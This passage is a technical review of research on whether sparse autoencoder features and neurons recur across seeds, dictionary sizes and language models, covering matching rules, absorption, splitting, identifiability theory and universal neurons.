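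Many of the unmatched features had a recognizable counterpart. Even at 5 million tokens, 67% of the Gemma BatchTopK features had the same partner in the reference whether matched by encoder or by decoder, but the cosines were usually below 0.7.

These results concern the effect of the amount of data, and they may overstate how much would recur with a new dictionary seed. In two of the paper's three example pairs, both features have the same position in their dictionaries (entry 2782, for instance), which would be very unlikely if the two SAEs had started from different random weights.

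The paper also proves that, as the dataset grows, an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of it will converge to the same features as one trained on all of it, but only under certain conditions. The conditions include that training gets close to the best possible solution and that all the best solutions contain the same features. More data can't make up for a failure of either condition, and the plateau at 8% suggests that at least one fails for GPT-2.

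### Why 30% and 52% are compatible

Paulo and Belrose's 30% for Llama is the share of features with a match in one other dictionary, while Gerasimov and colleagues' 52% for GPT-2 is the share with a match in nearly all of 95 others. The GPT-2 figure comparable to 30% is the average reappearance score of about 75%, which is the expected share of features with a match in any one other run. The gap between the two results is therefore larger than the one between 30% and 52%.

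Some of the difference may come from the models and dictionaries. Llama 3 8B is over 60 times as large as GPT-2, and its dictionary had eight times as many entries. One set of SAEs was also trained on the output of a feedforward layer, and the other on the residual stream.

The share of features counted as recurring also depends on the matching rule. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder vectors, whereas Paulo and Belrose's stricter rule also uses the encoder. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) reports results under both kinds of rule. In one test on images of handwritten digits, 48% of features had a decoder match, but only 1.7% met the stricter rule. For TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, below 10% had a decoder match and below 2% met the stricter rule.

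Pythia-160M allows a closer comparison because both teams trained 32,768-entry dictionaries on it. Paulo and Belrose found no match in eight other dictionaries for about 35% of features, while Gerasimov and colleagues classed 9.6% as unstable at layer 7. Model size and dictionary width can't explain this gap. Training length probably can't either, since Paulo and Belrose trained for longer by default, which should have increased their overlap. The most likely causes are therefore the matching rule and the choice of activations.

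### Making dictionaries more consistent

Researchers have tried several ways to make different runs agree, the simplest of which is to penalize large weights in the SAE. Jedryszek and Crook added an L2 penalty (the sum of the squared weights) to TopK training on Pythia-70M. Among features still in use, the share that met the strict matching rule across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. Steering also worked in 13.0% of trials, up from 6.3%.

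However, the penalty eliminated about 90% of the dictionary. With 40 active entries, 1,699 features remained, compared with 16,384 without the penalty. The number of shared features therefore rose much less than the percentage, from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary and that an ordinary SAE of that size would learn similar features, but they didn't test this.

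Gerasimov and colleagues tried changing how the loss weighs reconstruction errors. Ordinary squared error depends mostly on the directions in which activations vary most, so an SAE has little reason to get the other directions right. They replaced it with

rᵀ (Σ + λI)^(−α) r

where r is the reconstruction error, Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. Setting α to 0 gives the ordinary loss, and raising it towards 1 gives more weight to directions with little variance. Higher values of α could reduce instability, but they made explained variance much worse.

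*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) requires each decoder vector to be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that add up to 1, whereas an ordinary SAE lets it point in any direction. Its dictionary is D = WA, where the rows of A are activations and each row of W holds the weights for one feature. Because every run builds its features from the same data points, their dictionaries can differ less.

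For ordinary TopK SAEs trained on DINOv2 with four different seeds, features matched one-to-one had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5. Archetypal SAEs, which require each feature to be a weighted average of the model's activations, were much more stable. A relaxed version, which lets features move slightly outside the set of such averages, kept most of this stability and reconstructed about as well as ordinary SAEs.

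All of these results are for vision models. Gerasimov and colleagues tried the method on text activations but couldn't get competitive reconstruction. *Beyond SAEs* left it out of its comparison because the method didn't give stable results in the paper's own settings. So there is little reason yet to expect it to work for language models.

**Ordered features.** An ordinary SAE's loss stays the same if its entries are shuffled. Matryoshka SAEs partly remove this freedom by requiring a few leading portions of the dictionary, such as the first quarter of the entries, to reconstruct the activation on their own. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, extend this to every possible cut-off:

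L = average over ℓ of ‖x − x̂(ℓ)‖²

where x̂(ℓ) is the reconstruction from the first ℓ entries only. They prove that the best solution recovers the true features in order of frequency, provided that each activation is an exact sum of at most m features and that any 2m features are linearly independent. On synthetic data with 100 known features, the average cosine between learned and true features was 0.81, compared with 0.48 for an ordinary SAE.

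On Gemma-2 2B, with a dictionary of 4,096 entries, the method's earliest features were more stable than those of Matryoshka SAEs, but the advantage disappeared somewhere between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 features. Average stability over the whole dictionary was lower, and reconstruction was slightly worse. A fixed order doesn't by itself make features more reproducible, since matching algorithms ignore order. The method may still suit someone who only needs a short list of the most important features.

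**Sparse coding.** *Beyond SAEs* blames part of the problem on the encoder, which has to guess the strength of every feature in a single step. Poor guesses then lead to poor updates of the dictionary. Its method, ConSDL, has no encoder and instead solves a small optimization problem for each activation x:

minimize ½‖x − W_dec a − b_dec‖² + λ‖a‖₁, with every strength in a at least 0

It then recomputes the strengths of the selected features without the λ term, because that term makes them too small. A further penalty applies when features that are active together point in nearly the same direction.

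Across two vision and two language models, the average cosine between matched features was 0.84. This is 17.6% higher than the average for six types of SAE but only 1.9% higher than the best of them. The correlation between the strengths of matched features across inputs was 13.3% higher than with the best alternative. In the largest dictionaries on Pythia-160M, training took about ten times as long per token as for TopK, and computing the features of a new activation took about 22 times as long. The experiments covered only small models, with 768-dimensional activations.

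The study also shows that a consistency score can be misleading. Without the penalty on similar features, the average cosine on Pythia-160M was higher (0.84 compared with 0.81), but about a quarter of the dictionary was near-duplicates. On synthetic data, at least, agreement between seeds correlated strongly (0.90) with how well the dictionary recovered the true features across methods and settings.

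*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) leaves training unchanged and averages the reconstructions of several SAEs that differ only in their initial weights. This makes reconstruction less dependent on any one seed, but it keeps the features that only one run found.

Gerasimov and colleagues are more selective. They pool features from several dictionaries, adding each one only if its cosine similarity to every feature already in the pool is below 0.7. They then initialize a new SAE with the 16,384 features that have the highest reappearance scores and train it briefly, on about 2 million tokens.

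The new SAE had far fewer unstable features than an ordinary one and explained nearly as much variance. Its results on standard SAE tests were mixed but similar overall to the ordinary SAE's. An SAE built from the least reproducible features did worse than one given the same brief training from random weights.

Pooling avoids the usual trade-off between stability and reconstruction, but it requires training several dictionaries to produce one. The new dictionary is stable partly because its features were selected for having recurred. During the brief training, some of these features drifted towards directions that recur less often. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that the less stable directions are useful for reconstruction and not just random artifacts.

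## Why two dictionaries of the same network disagree

The SAE loss has many local optima, so two dictionaries of the same network can differ. This does not explain why both can reconstruct the activations about equally well. One reason is that dictionaries can divide the same content into larger or smaller pieces. Another is that different sets of directions can span the same subspace. A dictionary may also have too few entries for everything the network represents, and training may fail to find the best dictionary even when one exists.

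### Splitting and composition

A broad feature in a small dictionary often corresponds to several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, a pattern researchers call feature splitting. For example, a feature for mathematics may become separate features for algebra and geometry.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether larger dictionaries contain anything besides split versions of the features in smaller ones. They trained SAEs with 768 to 98,304 entries on one layer of GPT-2, then inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If reconstruction improved, the feature carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it got worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information, and the reconstruction included it twice. When they moved features from the 1,536-entry dictionary to the 768-entry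 one, features whose highest cosine similarity to any feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 tended to improve reconstruction, and the rest tended to worsen it. The larger dictionary had 657 features with no close counterpart in the smaller one. One of them responded to "make sure", and its nearest neighbours had cosine similarities of about 0.3.

Larger dictionaries also merge features. Suppose a network represents three colors and three shapes. A dictionary with six features uses two of them, such as "blue" and "square", to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, uses only one. Training for sparsity therefore favors the larger dictionary, although it adds no information. If "blue" and "square" are at right angles and contribute equally, the "blue square" direction has a cosine of 0.71 with each, just above the usual threshold. A feature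 that combines three such properties has a cosine of 0.58 with each, so it matches none of them.

Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder vectors of a GPT-2 dictionary to see how common such compounds are. This second SAE had 2,304 entries and used about four per vector. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. But it explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, so such compounds don't account for everything in the larger dictionary.

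Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a single correct list of features. Their evidence is about size, but two equally large dictionaries may also disagree because they divide topics differently. One run could divide a topic finely and leave another whole, while a second run does the reverse.

### Absorption

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a less tidy form of splitting, which arises when one feature is active every time another is. The word "short" always starts with S, so an ideal dictionary would use two features for it, "starts with S" and "short". An SAE can use one feature instead of two by adding the "starts with S" direction to the "short" feature and switching off the general feature on that word. The "short" feature has then absorbed part of the general one.

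Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption with four synthetic features at right angles. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four entries recovered all of them. They then made one feature, the child, occur only alongside another, the parent. The SAE's entry for the child pointed along the sum of the two features' directions, and its entry for the parent stayed off whenever the child was present. They also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this setup.

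The same thing happened in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B. A feature that detected most words starting with S missed "short", and a feature for "short" was active instead. The "short" feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, but it was about five times as strong on this word as the general feature was on others, so it added a similar amount of that direction. When the researchers removed that component, the "short" feature no longer had much effect on the model's answer about the first letter. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones.

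Some matching rules can fail to detect absorption. In the synthetic example, the parent feature is active on fewer inputs but keeps its decoder direction, so comparing decoder vectors would miss the change. The child's direction does change, and its cosine with the original is 0.71.

Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of seed dependence, although two dictionaries will differ if their runs absorb different words. Absorption is more common with fewer active entries and longer training, yet both changes made their dictionaries agree more. Only the effect of width is consistent with absorption being the main cause, since wider dictionaries have more absorption and agreed less. They found no absorption in their own SAEs, but the available test was not designed for the feedforward layers they studied.

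### Different bases for the same subspace

Two dictionaries can disagree about every feature and still contain the same information. Let dictionary A consist of the three coordinate axes, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Let dictionary B consist of

B1 = (2, −1, 2)/3

B2 = (2, 2, −1)/3

B3 = (−1, 2, 2)/3

These vectors also have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The cosines between the two dictionaries are:

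| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.667 | 0.667 | −0.333 |
| A2 | −0.333 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| A3 | 0.667 | −0.333 | 0.667 |

No feature in one dictionary has a cosine above 0.667 with any feature in the other, so at a threshold of 0.7 the dictionaries share no features. But both span the whole three-dimensional space, so any vector built from one can be built exactly from the other if strengths can be negative.

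Sparsity can decide between A and B, depending on which activations the network produces. Here are three activations with the strengths that each dictionary needs to build them:

| Activation | Strengths in A | Strengths in B |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0) | 3, 0, 0 | 2, 2, −1 |
| (4, 1, 1) | 4, 1, 1 | 3, 3, 0 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

If most activations lie along a single axis, like the first, A is clearly better because it needs one feature where B needs three, and one of B's strengths is negative, which ordinary SAEs don't allow. B is better for activations like the second. If all three features are always active together, as in the last row, both dictionaries use three entries and the tie remains. The tie also remains if activations spread evenly in all directions, because then no set of axes is sparser than another.

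The type of SAE matters too. An L1 penalty depends on total strength, which in this example is the same in A and B whenever both can build the activation without negative strengths (6 in each case for the second row). So the penalty favors neither dictionary on those activations, even when one uses fewer features. In a TopK SAE, using fewer than k entries helps only if the saved entries reduce the error elsewhere.

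### Concepts with several dimensions

Some concepts may have no natural axes. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied concepts whose values vary continuously or in a cycle, such as temperatures, years and days of the week. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for each concept lie on a curved shape with few dimensions, which they call a manifold. The days of the week, for example, form a loop. Moving an activation along this loop from Wednesday towards Thursday changed the model's output smoothly, so the shape affects what the model does.

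An SAE can represent such a curve with a small group of features that spans the space around it and is active at every point. Bhalla and colleagues call this capture. An SAE can also use many local features, each active on only part of the curve. With SAEs of five types, they rebuilt each curve from its best features and needed far more features than the curve's space had dimensions. The features partly overlapped, a pattern they call dilution. On the curve for calendar years, most SAEs learned some features that responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade.

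Features can tile a curve in many equally good ways. One run could center a feature on 1984 and another on 1987. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this could explain why dictionaries vary between runs. They also found that decoder cosine was a poor way to identify features belonging to the same concept, and that statistics about which features were active together worked better. A matching rule based on direction may therefore fail to match two groups of features that cover the same curve.

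Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) show in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that ordinary one-dimensional features can also produce such curves if their activity is correlated. They reproduced the curves for dates and colors from small sets of features. A curve alone therefore does not show that a network has no preferred set of directions.

### The subspace of unstable features

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether the unstable features of GPT-2 dictionaries are different descriptions of a common subspace. They first measured how many dimensions these features occupy, using the effective rank of their decoder vectors:

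effective rank = exp(−Σₖ pₖ log pₖ), with pₖ = σₖ / Σⱼ σⱼ

The σₖ are the singular values of the matrix of decoder vectors, and they measure how much the vectors extend in each of the matrix's main directions. The effective rank is n if the vectors extend equally in n directions, and lower if a few of those directions dominate.

In sets of equal size, unstable features had an effective rank of 0.59 to 0.65 of the activation dimension, and stable features had 0.80 to 0.81. The 0.59 is for features that reappeared in at most 1% of other runs. These activations have 768 dimensions, so unstable features occupy roughly 450 to 500 of them and stable features about 620.

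The main directions of one run's unstable features covered nearly as much of a second run's unstable features as the second run's own main directions did. A classifier trained to recognize unstable features from their decoder vectors in one run also worked almost as well in another. So unstable features occupy a similar part of activation space in every run, even though the individual directions rarely recur.

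This is weaker than saying that the runs found the same few dimensions. A random 450-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space would cover 59% of a typical vector's squared length, so coverage is high partly because the subspace is large. The close agreement between the results within and across runs is better evidence, because it also holds with fewer directions.

Gerasimov and colleagues also built a 32-dimensional synthetic example with 80 ordinary features and 20 that all lay in one plane (a block of rank 2). Each activation was the sum of eight features. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the ordinary features almost perfectly. The features associated with the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25, although the subspaces they formed were more similar across seeds than expected by chance.

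Rotation within the plane can't fully explain the 0.25. Two directions match if they are within 46 degrees of each other, so four evenly spaced features would match every direction in the plane. Some of the learned features must therefore point partly out of the plane or cover it unevenly.

The SAE's errors still contained information about the original 20 features. The researchers selected activations on which exactly one unstable feature was active, added back what the SAE had failed to reconstruct, and clustered the results. The cluster centers were closer to the original features than the SAE's own directions were. But this method requires knowing how many features to look for, and putting the new directions into the SAE didn't improve its reconstruction.

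Gerasimov and colleagues present all this as evidence for one way instability can arise. They caution that it doesn't prove every unstable feature in a real model arises this way, and that which features count as unstable depends on the thresholds they chose.

### Limited space and rare features

A dictionary with fewer entries than the network has features must leave some out. Leaving out a feature increases the average error roughly in proportion to the product of how often the feature is active and the square of its strength. Common, strong features therefore get entries first, and the remaining entries go to rare features that are all about equally useful. Suppose a dictionary has room for 1,000 of 5,000 such rare features, and each run ends up with a random selection. A rare feature found in one run has a 20% chance of appearing in another.

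Feature frequencies in GPT-2 fit this account. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. If limited space were the only problem, wider dictionaries should agree more, but in the seed experiments they often agreed less. The extra entries may split existing features or capture even rarer ones.

Training can also miss the true features when the data contains enough information to identify them. *Beyond SAEs* tested this on synthetic activations with 768 dimensions and about 60 active features each. The true features were random directions, with no shared plane or hierarchy to make them ambiguous. With 3,072 true features, the average cosine between a TopK SAE's features and the true ones was 0.98. It fell to 0.81 with 6,144 features, 0.23 with 9,216 and 0.18 with 12,288. All the features were equally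 common in these tests, and recovery was generally worse when some were much rarer than others. ConSDL, the paper's method without an encoder, recovered nearly all of the features in every setting, so the data was sufficient to identify them.

### When the features are identifiable

Peng and colleagues give conditions under which a network does have one correct list of features, which they call atoms. They assume that every activation has the form

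f(x) = A z(x)

where the columns of A are the directions of M atoms and z(x) holds their strengths. The strengths are never negative, and at most K of them are above zero. They also assume that

‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for some fixed γ > 0 and every vector v with at most 2K nonzero entries. This ensures that two different sparse combinations of atoms never produce the same activation. Finally, every combination of K atoms must occur, with strengths that vary freely enough.

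Their first theorem is that no other dictionary can then reproduce the activations exactly with fewer than K active entries, or with M entries in total and K active. A dictionary with fewer than M entries must activate at least 2K of them on some inputs.

These assumptions exclude several of the problem cases above. A single "blue square" direction can't reproduce a strong blue with a weak square, so it fails once strengths vary freely. Features that always occur together violate the assumption that features occur in every combination. Any three directions in a plane can cancel out, which violates the inequality if K is at least 2. The theorem is therefore compatible with Gerasimov and colleagues' example. Which of the two better describes a real network remains an empirical question.

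The second theorem covers dictionaries that are too small and only approximate. It applies to any dictionary that has the right sparsity K and a loss within a constant factor of the best possible for its size. The inputs must also be varied enough, so that each atom is sometimes active without any given other atom. The dictionary then recovers atom i whenever

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

Here pᵢ is the share of inputs on which atom i is active, m is the size of the dictionary, and C is a constant. T(m) is the total frequency of all atoms except the m most common. So a dictionary recovers the most common atoms first, and a larger dictionary also recovers rarer ones.

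Two runs that meet these conditions will share the most common atoms, whatever their seeds. The theorem guarantees nothing about the rarer atoms, and the guaranteed part can be small. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom is proportional to 1/i², the guaranteed number grows with √m, so quadrupling the dictionary size only about doubles it. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees. But the failures in *Beyond SAEs* suggest that wide SAEs may not always reach a low enough loss to meet the theorem's conditions.

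The third theorem allows for hierarchies, in which a parent atom is active whenever one of its two children is. A large enough dictionary recovers features that are active on the same inputs as the parent and each child, again starting with the most common families. It doesn't necessarily recover their directions, because for any λ ≥ 0

z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p + λz_c) a_p + z_c (a_c − λa_p)

where p stands for the parent and c for the child. Both sides describe the same activation, and the features are active on the same inputs, but the child's direction differs. If parent and child are at right angles and λ is 1.1, the cosine between the two versions of the child is 0.67. Two dictionaries could therefore agree about exactly when a feature is active and still fail to match at 0.7.

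Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in 4,096-entry dictionaries had a match at 0.7 in each of five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072 entries. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis.

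Peng and colleagues also found cases where splitting reversed. At 2,048 entries, the feature for words starting with "a" covered only 24% to 39% of those starting with "ab", "ap" or "as", which had their own features. At 131,072 entries, a general "a" feature covered at least 93% of each group, and the narrower features remained. The dip in coverage disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active entries as the largest ones, so some splitting may come from forcing dictionaries to be too sparse. These results cover only embedding models. Peng and colleagues suggest next testing the residual stream, where much of the evidence for splitting comes from.

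### What a missing match can mean

The worked example shows that every feature in a dictionary can be unshared purely because of the tool. When the dictionaries come from different networks, an unshared feature may reflect a real difference between them, but the second dictionary may instead have split the feature, merged it with others, described its subspace along different axes or left it out. None of these studies measures how much each cause contributes.

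When a dictionary leaves a feature out, unlike in the other cases, the information is missing from the dictionary, though not necessarily from the network. Rare features are the most likely to be left out. If a rare feature of one model has no match in another model's dictionary, that is therefore weak evidence that the second model lacks it.

Testing the second model's activations directly would be more informative. Chanin and colleagues trained linear probes (simple classifiers fitted to labelled activations) to recognize the first letter of a word. The probes did better than the best single features of every Gemma SAE in the comparison, so the activations contained information about first letters that those features missed.

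## How much recurs across network seeds, sizes and architectures

The smallest change that produces a different network is a new network seed, with the same design and training data. Even then, comparing networks through their SAE dictionaries mixes differences between the networks with differences between the SAEs. Some researchers avoid the SAE differences by comparing neurons, which are part of the network itself.

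### Neurons across network seeds

A transformer's neurons are in its feedforward layers. Each computes one number and passes it through a nonlinear function. Because the function acts on each neuron separately, neurons are natural axes, unlike the coordinates of the residual stream. So it makes sense to ask whether a neuron in one network has a counterpart in another.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, tested this on five versions of GPT-2 medium with different seeds, using 100 million tokens of text. For each neuron in the first model, they found the most correlated neuron in each of the other four. They then repeated the search after replacing the neurons in each layer of the other models with random mixtures of those neurons. The difference is the neuron's excess correlation:

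excess = average over the four models of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a random mixture)

Subtracting the second term removes any similarity that an arbitrary set of axes would also show. The researchers called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, though they note there is no principled threshold. Only 1,253 of the first model's 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed. The share was also about 1.3% in Pythia-160M, but 4.2% in GPT-2 small.

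The choice of comparison model made little difference. A neuron's best correlation in the most similar model was only 0.05 higher on average than in the least similar one, and about 0.1 higher for universal neurons. So a neuron with a good counterpart in one of these models usually had one in all of them.

Universal neurons were off most of the time and occasionally very active, as expected of neurons that respond to a single property. The most common kind responded to one word or part of a word. Others responded to a particular letter (18 of the 26 letters had such a neuron), to a comma just before the current token, to the token's position in the text, or to grammatical properties such as plurals. Some responded to topics, such as medicine or places in Canada. Many were near duplicates, including 105 that responded to the marker at the start of a text, so the 1,253 universal neurons represent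 fewer than 1,253 distinct properties.

Networks can have similar kinds of neurons at similar depths even if few of their individual neurons match. In all five networks, neurons that raise the probability of a particular set of next tokens, such as years, became more common from about the middle layers onwards. Near the final layer, neurons that lower the probability of such a set largely replaced them. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters showed much the same pattern.

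Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have a lower share of universal neurons, which would explain the higher figure for GPT-2 small, but they leave the question open. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia-160M has a lower share than GPT-2 small despite having the same number of layers and dimensions.

### When universal neurons appear and what they do

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five GPT-2 small models through training. They measured correlations on 5 million tokens, comparing the first model with one other at a time. At a correlation threshold of 0.5, 4.7% of neurons were universal at 100,000 steps, a quarter of the way through training, and 5.7% were at 300,000 steps. The exact share depends heavily on the threshold. At 300,000 steps, it was 11.3% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.4% with a threshold of 0.6, though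 the trend was the same at all three thresholds. Most of the neurons that ever became universal had done so by the first checkpoint. Over 80% of the neurons universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, rising to more than 90% in the last two layers.

The researchers then set the outputs of all universal neurons to zero, which changed the model's predictions substantially. Doing the same to all the other neurons had a minimal effect. Taken at face value, this means that about 94% of the neurons in the feedforward layers contribute almost nothing to the model's predictions, which would be remarkable and needs replication.

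Part of the explanation may be that universal neurons have unusually large weights, as Gurnee and colleagues found, so removing one has a larger effect than removing a typical neuron. Much of the damage also came from the first layer. Neurons that identify single words are concentrated in the first two layers, so the model may have lost information about which word it had just processed. If so, the experiment is better evidence that basic word recognition matters than that shared neurons matter in general.

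### Why features recur more than neurons

A low share of universal neurons doesn't mean that the networks represent different things. If they use superposition, each neuron responds to a mixture of features, and there are many ways to distribute the same features over neurons. Suppose a neuron in network A has strength f₁ + f₂ and the most similar neuron in network B has strength f₁ + f₃, where the three features are independent and vary equally. Then

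correlation = Var(f₁) / (Var(f₁) + Var(f₂)) = 0.5

The neurons correlate at only 0.5, although both networks represent f₁. A dictionary that separated the features would recover f₁ from each network, and the two recovered features would have a correlation of 1.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, an early Anthropic paper on SAEs, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained two one-layer transformers with 512 neurons each, changing only the random seed. They then trained a dictionary of 4,096 features on each network's neuron activations. The median correlation between a feature in the first dictionary and its most correlated feature in the second was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

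This comparison somewhat favors features, because each feature had 4,096 candidates for a match and each neuron had only 512. Some features are also easy to match because they respond to a single token. When the researchers randomly shuffled a network's weights and trained a dictionary on it, many of the features were single-token features like these. They couldn't find sensible interpretations for the others, which suggests that the richer features in the trained networks came from learning.

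Bricken and colleagues suggest that some features may have low correlations because the dictionaries split features differently or because the networks learned different features. Their experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because the dictionary seed changed along with the network seed.

The researchers also checked whether matched features have the same effect on predictions. In one pair, both features were active on an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations, with a correlation of 0.98, but their effects on the probabilities of all possible next tokens were negatively correlated. Both features strongly promoted the full stop that comes next in such citations. Their effects on other tokens were small and unrelated, and most of those tokens were implausible there. When the researchers counted only a feature's effect on the token that actually came next, features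 with similar activations generally had similar effects. At least in one-layer models, then, activation correlation is a reasonable guide to similarity in both activations and effects.

Some features also recurred across larger differences between models. One responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as text. The researchers had already seen a neuron for base64 in models with a different activation function. The feature appeared so reliably that they used it to check that a dictionary had trained properly. They also found counterparts of features that other groups had reported, such as detectors for German and French text. This evidence is anecdotal, because people are more likely to notice and report features they recognize.

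### The same algorithm with different features

Nobody has a full list of the features that a language model could have learned, but researchers can come closer to one for small networks trained on mathematical tasks. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks on group operations. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements, subject to a few conditions. One example is S₅, the set of 120 ways to reorder five objects, where combining two elements means carrying out one reordering after the other. The network takes two elements, a and b, as input and is trained to predict the result, ab.

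The simplest case is addition on a clock with n hours. A network can represent the number a as the angle 2πka/n, where k is a whole number called the frequency. It stores the sine and cosine of this angle, does the same for b, and combines them to get the sine and cosine for a + b. It then gives each possible answer c the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n)

This is largest when c is the correct answer. One frequency can be enough, but networks often combine several, which makes the correct answer stand out more.

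For other groups, matrices replace angles. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each element, such that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two elements. The score becomes

tr ρ(abc⁻¹)

where tr is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal, and c⁻¹ is the element that undoes c. The score is highest when c = ab, because abc⁻¹ then changes nothing. Each group has a limited list of irreducible representations, which are the ones that can't be broken down into smaller ones. They play the role of the frequencies, and each gives a different version of the algorithm.

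Chughtai and colleagues found evidence of this algorithm in networks of two designs trained on seven groups. But when they trained 50 networks on S₅ with different seeds, the networks varied in which representations they used and how many. The most common combination was the sign representation, which records only whether a reordering takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the standard representation, which uses 4 × 4 matrices. Some networks used other representations instead of these or alongside them.

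The researchers distinguish strong universality, in which similarly trained networks learn the same features and circuits, from weak universality, in which they follow the same principles but implement them in somewhat arbitrary ways. They conclude that their results support only the weak form.

An unmatched feature doesn't necessarily contain knowledge that the other network lacks. Suppose two clock networks add modulo 113, one using frequency 3 and the other frequency 5. Across all inputs, the correlation between cos(2π·3a/113) and cos(2π·5a/113) is exactly zero. A matching rule based on activations would therefore find no shared features, even though both networks can add equally well using the same method.

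### Later corrections

Later work has changed both parts of this account. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) proposed a different algorithm for the same kind of network. In this algorithm, neurons sort the elements into equal-sized classes called cosets, such as all reorderings that move the first object to third place. The network then uses these classes to rule out wrong answers.

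In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that the neurons have the properties described in both papers, but that neither paper explains how the neurons work together. They proposed a more complete account and tested it on 100 networks trained on S₅. For each network, they used the account to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy without running the network on every input. This minimum was at least 95% for 45 of the networks, but zero for about half. Many of the networks with a minimum of zero departed from the account in specific ways, such as by lacking some of the neurons it requires. Researchers can therefore explain only about half of these very small networks in detail, which weakens the claim that all of them use the same algorithm.

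The seed affects which representations a network learns, but Wu and colleagues also found that some are more likely than others. S₅ has two representations with 4 × 4 matrices, and networks learn the standard one much more often than the other. A complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the standard representation and 100 for the other. The size of an underlying structure determines this minimum, and ranking all the representations by that size gives the same order as ranking them by how often Chughtai and colleagues' networks had learned them.

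In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) went further and used the symmetry of the task to predict, before training, which subspace the network's embeddings (the vectors it assigns to the group's elements) should end up in. For S₅, the theory leaves two candidates, each with 16 of the 120 possible dimensions. All 20 networks they trained favored the same one. They don't know why, though the reason may be the difference that Wu and colleagues found in the number of neurons needed.

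The subspace also affects how quickly networks learn. Networks normally took a median of 64,050 training steps to reach 95% accuracy on new examples. When Jeong and colleagues confined the embeddings to the predicted subspace from the start, the networks took 150 steps.

These results don't rule out differences between seeds. At the end of training, the median network had about 90% of its embeddings (measured by squared length) in the predicted subspace. But eight of the 20 had only 33% to 58% there and still solved the task, so they could still differ outside it. The preference between the two candidate subspaces was also easy to reverse. A random start puts about 13% of the embeddings in each, and raising the share in the less favored one to 18% made it win in all ten runs.

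Much of what looked arbitrary in these networks was therefore predictable from the task and the resources each solution requires. Jeong and colleagues' method needs a task with a known algebraic structure, so it doesn't extend to ordinary language.

### Models of different sizes

Lan and colleagues' clearest comparison of sizes is between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The models belong to the same family, but the first has 26 layers and 2,304 dimensions, and the second has 42 layers and 3,584 dimensions. Each dictionary had 16,384 features.

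For the features left after pairing and filtering, the SVCCA score between layer 11 of the smaller model and layer 21 of the larger one was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. The RSA score was only 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for random pairs.

The two scores can differ because SVCCA can stretch or squash either space to find a match, whereas RSA compares the distances as they are. So the two sets of features correspond well linearly, but the distances within each set agree only weakly. RSA may also be low because most directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles. The distances between them are then almost equal, and small errors can change the ranking that RSA depends on.

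The 0.70 applies only to the minority of features that passed the filters (10% to 30% of pairs in the main comparisons), and the discarded ones may still be shared. Lan and colleagues ran the same procedure on Gemma-1-2B and its instruction-tuned version, which is the same network after some further training. Such a small change should preserve most features, but only about 50% of pairs passed the filters. SVCCA was 0.84 and RSA was 0.25. Compared with these scores, both the SVCCA and RSA scores for the two sizes of Gemma-2 are fairly high.

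Middle layers were the most similar, and the first layer never scored significantly above chance. In the Pythia comparison, layers 2 and 3 of the six-layer model were most similar to layers 4 to 7 of the twelve-layer model. For layer 25 of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, whose dictionaries differed in width and type, only 7% of pairs passed the filters, and the SVCCA score was 0.3.

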